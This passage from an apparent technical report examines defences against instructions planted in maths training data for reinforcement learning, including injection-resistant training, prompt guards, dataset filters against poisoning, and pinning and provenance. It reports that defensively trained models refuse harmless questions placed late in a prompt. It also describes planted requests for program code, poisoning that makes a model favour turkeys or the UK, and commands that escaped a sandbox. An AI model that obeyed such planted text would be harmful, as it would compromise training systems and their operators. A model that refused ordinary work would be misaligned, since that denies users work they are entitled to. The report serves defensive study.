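Putting the problem in a data block can mark where it begins and ends, but not which sentences within it are legitimate, unless someone has already separated them. The team would write a fixed instruction, such as "solve the problem in the data block and give a list of numbers", and the text about Katy's coffee would be data. But the question "How many teaspoons of sugar did she use?" is also an instruction, and so is the request for a zero matrix when no inverse exists. The model has to follow these parts of the data and ignore a request for BANANA, although all three may appear in the same paragraph and concern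 the form or content of the answer.

The fixed instruction might still help, because it asks for a list of numbers and program code would conflict with that. This setup resembles putting a formatting rule in the system message under the instruction hierarchy. Shbita and colleagues didn't test training problems arranged this way.

They also didn't report how resistance changed during reinforcement learning. Their models went through five rounds of GRPO, two of them on mathematics, and then a final stage with about 1,000 examples of resisting injections. The researchers put that stage last so that the GRPO rounds, which didn't reward resistance, couldn't weaken it. A planted problem would act during those rounds, before the final protection was in place. A team that trains a resistant model further on mathematics should therefore measure its resistance again.

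Defensive training can also teach a model to react to the wrong features. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to resist injections, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They put two harmless questions in one prompt. When the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the Llama model trained with StruQ refused the first 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The original model refused the second 4 per cent of the time. Attacks often come late in the prompt in defensive training examples, so the model may have learned to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

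Training problems often end with a condition or a formatting rule. A model with this habit might refuse some of these problems and get a reward of 0. If it refused a problem in every rollout, it would learn nothing from that problem.

The researchers also tested prompt guards, separate programs that flag suspicious text before a model reads it. One of them, LakeraGuard, flagged 9.1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5 per cent of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. That comparison overstates the effect of the words, because the two groups contained different prompts. When the researchers removed the words from the second group, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7 per cent. The words mattered much more for another guard, ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9 to 23.8 per cent when they were removed.

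Li and colleagues measured how often defences rejected harmless text, not how often they missed attacks, so the results don't show that a planted maths problem would get through. The results still give a reason to doubt that a high detection rate on familiar attacks would carry over, because a defence that relies on position and vocabulary may do worse when planted text looks like part of the problem.

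### Screening and tracking the dataset

Removing planted text before training protects every later step, but the filter may have to find a single row among hundreds of thousands. In *Insider Training*, a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested filters against a different attack, in which an insider altered training data and rewards to make a model favour turkeys or the United Kingdom.

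For the reinforcement learning tests, the researchers took 500 prompts from a public dataset and replaced a quarter or half of them with prompts that encouraged the model to discuss the chosen subject. They tried three filters. The first looked for words unusually common compared with a clean dataset. The second looked for prompts closer in meaning to others in the suspect dataset than to those in the clean one. The third used GPT-5-mini to look for suspicious themes across the dataset and then check each prompt for them. As a baseline, they deleted about a tenth of the rows at random.

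| Filter | Turkey prompts caught | Handwritten UK prompts caught | UK prompts from an existing dataset caught | Clean prompts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11–12% |
| Word frequency | 32% | 11% | 6% | 1–3% |
| Similarity of meaning | 68% | 6% | 11% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 7% | 23% | 0–16% |

The best result, 68 per cent, would still leave about 40 of the 125 turkey prompts in the dataset. No filter caught more than 11 per cent of the handwritten UK prompts. One possible reason for the difference is that the original dataset mentions the United Kingdom in 2.2 per cent of its examples and turkeys in only 0.1 per cent, so extra mentions of turkeys are easier to notice.

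The filters also depend on a suitable clean dataset for comparison. When the researchers set the word-frequency filter to flag 10 per cent of clean rows, it flagged 77.6 per cent of a legitimate dataset of harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse. Similarly, a maths team that compared its data with general conversation could wrongly flag many legitimate problems.

These detection rates don't carry over directly to planted instructions. The two statistical filters rely on patterns across many rows, and one planted row may not create a pattern. But a model that reads each row could detect a request for program code in a matrix problem more easily than a friendly question about turkeys, because the request is much more out of place. That model might also follow the request, so a team should give it no tools and accept only a fixed label as its output.

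False alarms limit any filter of this kind. The prompt guards in Li and colleagues' tests flagged between 7.4 and 65.9 per cent of harmless prompts. If the lowest rate held for maths problems, a dataset of 100,000 would produce about 7,400 false alarms, and somebody would have to check or discard those problems.

More specific checks take less work. A team can run every numerical matrix in the reference answers through the parser described above and inspect those that fail. It can also use the difficulty filtering that many teams already do. If that step runs on an isolated machine with a safe grader, its log will list the rows for which a model gave program code instead of numbers. An instruction that the model ignores in those trials could still work later, so a log with no such rows doesn't prove that the dataset is free of injected instructions.

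Pinning a dataset means downloading one exact version, identified by a code computed from its contents, and using that version until somebody has reviewed a newer one. It prevents an attacker who takes over the owner's account from changing the data between two training runs. It doesn't help if the planted text was already in the chosen version.

Provenance is a record of where each row came from and what happened to it. It rarely stops an attack by itself, but once a bad row is discovered, it lets a team find copies and rewritten versions of that row and identify the runs that used them. It also lets the team treat sources differently, for example by reviewing forum posts more closely. The team should also fill in the dataset name with its own script, since that name selects the grader.

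| Defence | Link cut | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal parser or small matrix parser | The sink | The parser has no step that calls a function | Other sinks in the grader, crashes, and correct answers in unfamiliar notation |
| Blocked words or a trimmed namespace | What the grader accepts | ZAST.AI's string got past an accidental filter in verl | Harmful strings that the programmer didn't foresee |
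| Isolated grader | None, but it limits the damage after code runs | It removes access to keys, files and networks; ROME's commands still got out of a sandbox | Sandbox bugs, configuration mistakes and false rewards |
| Sandbox Fusion in verl | None, but it isolates programming answers | Barroyer's code makes it optional | Rule-based maths graders stay on the training host |
| LLMON | The model's obedience | Shbita and colleagues reduced successful injections to between 0.02 and 5.6% on published tests | Weak protection when the problem is itself the instruction; untested on planted training problems |
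| StruQ and SecAlign | The model's obedience | Li and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless questions | Reliance on position and vocabulary |
| Dataset filters | Entry into the dataset | Draganov and colleagues caught 6 to 68% of poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning tests | The study tested poisoning, and a single planted row may leave no statistical pattern |
| Pinned versions and provenance | Entry into the dataset, for later changes only | Pinning detects any change to the chosen version | Text that was already there |
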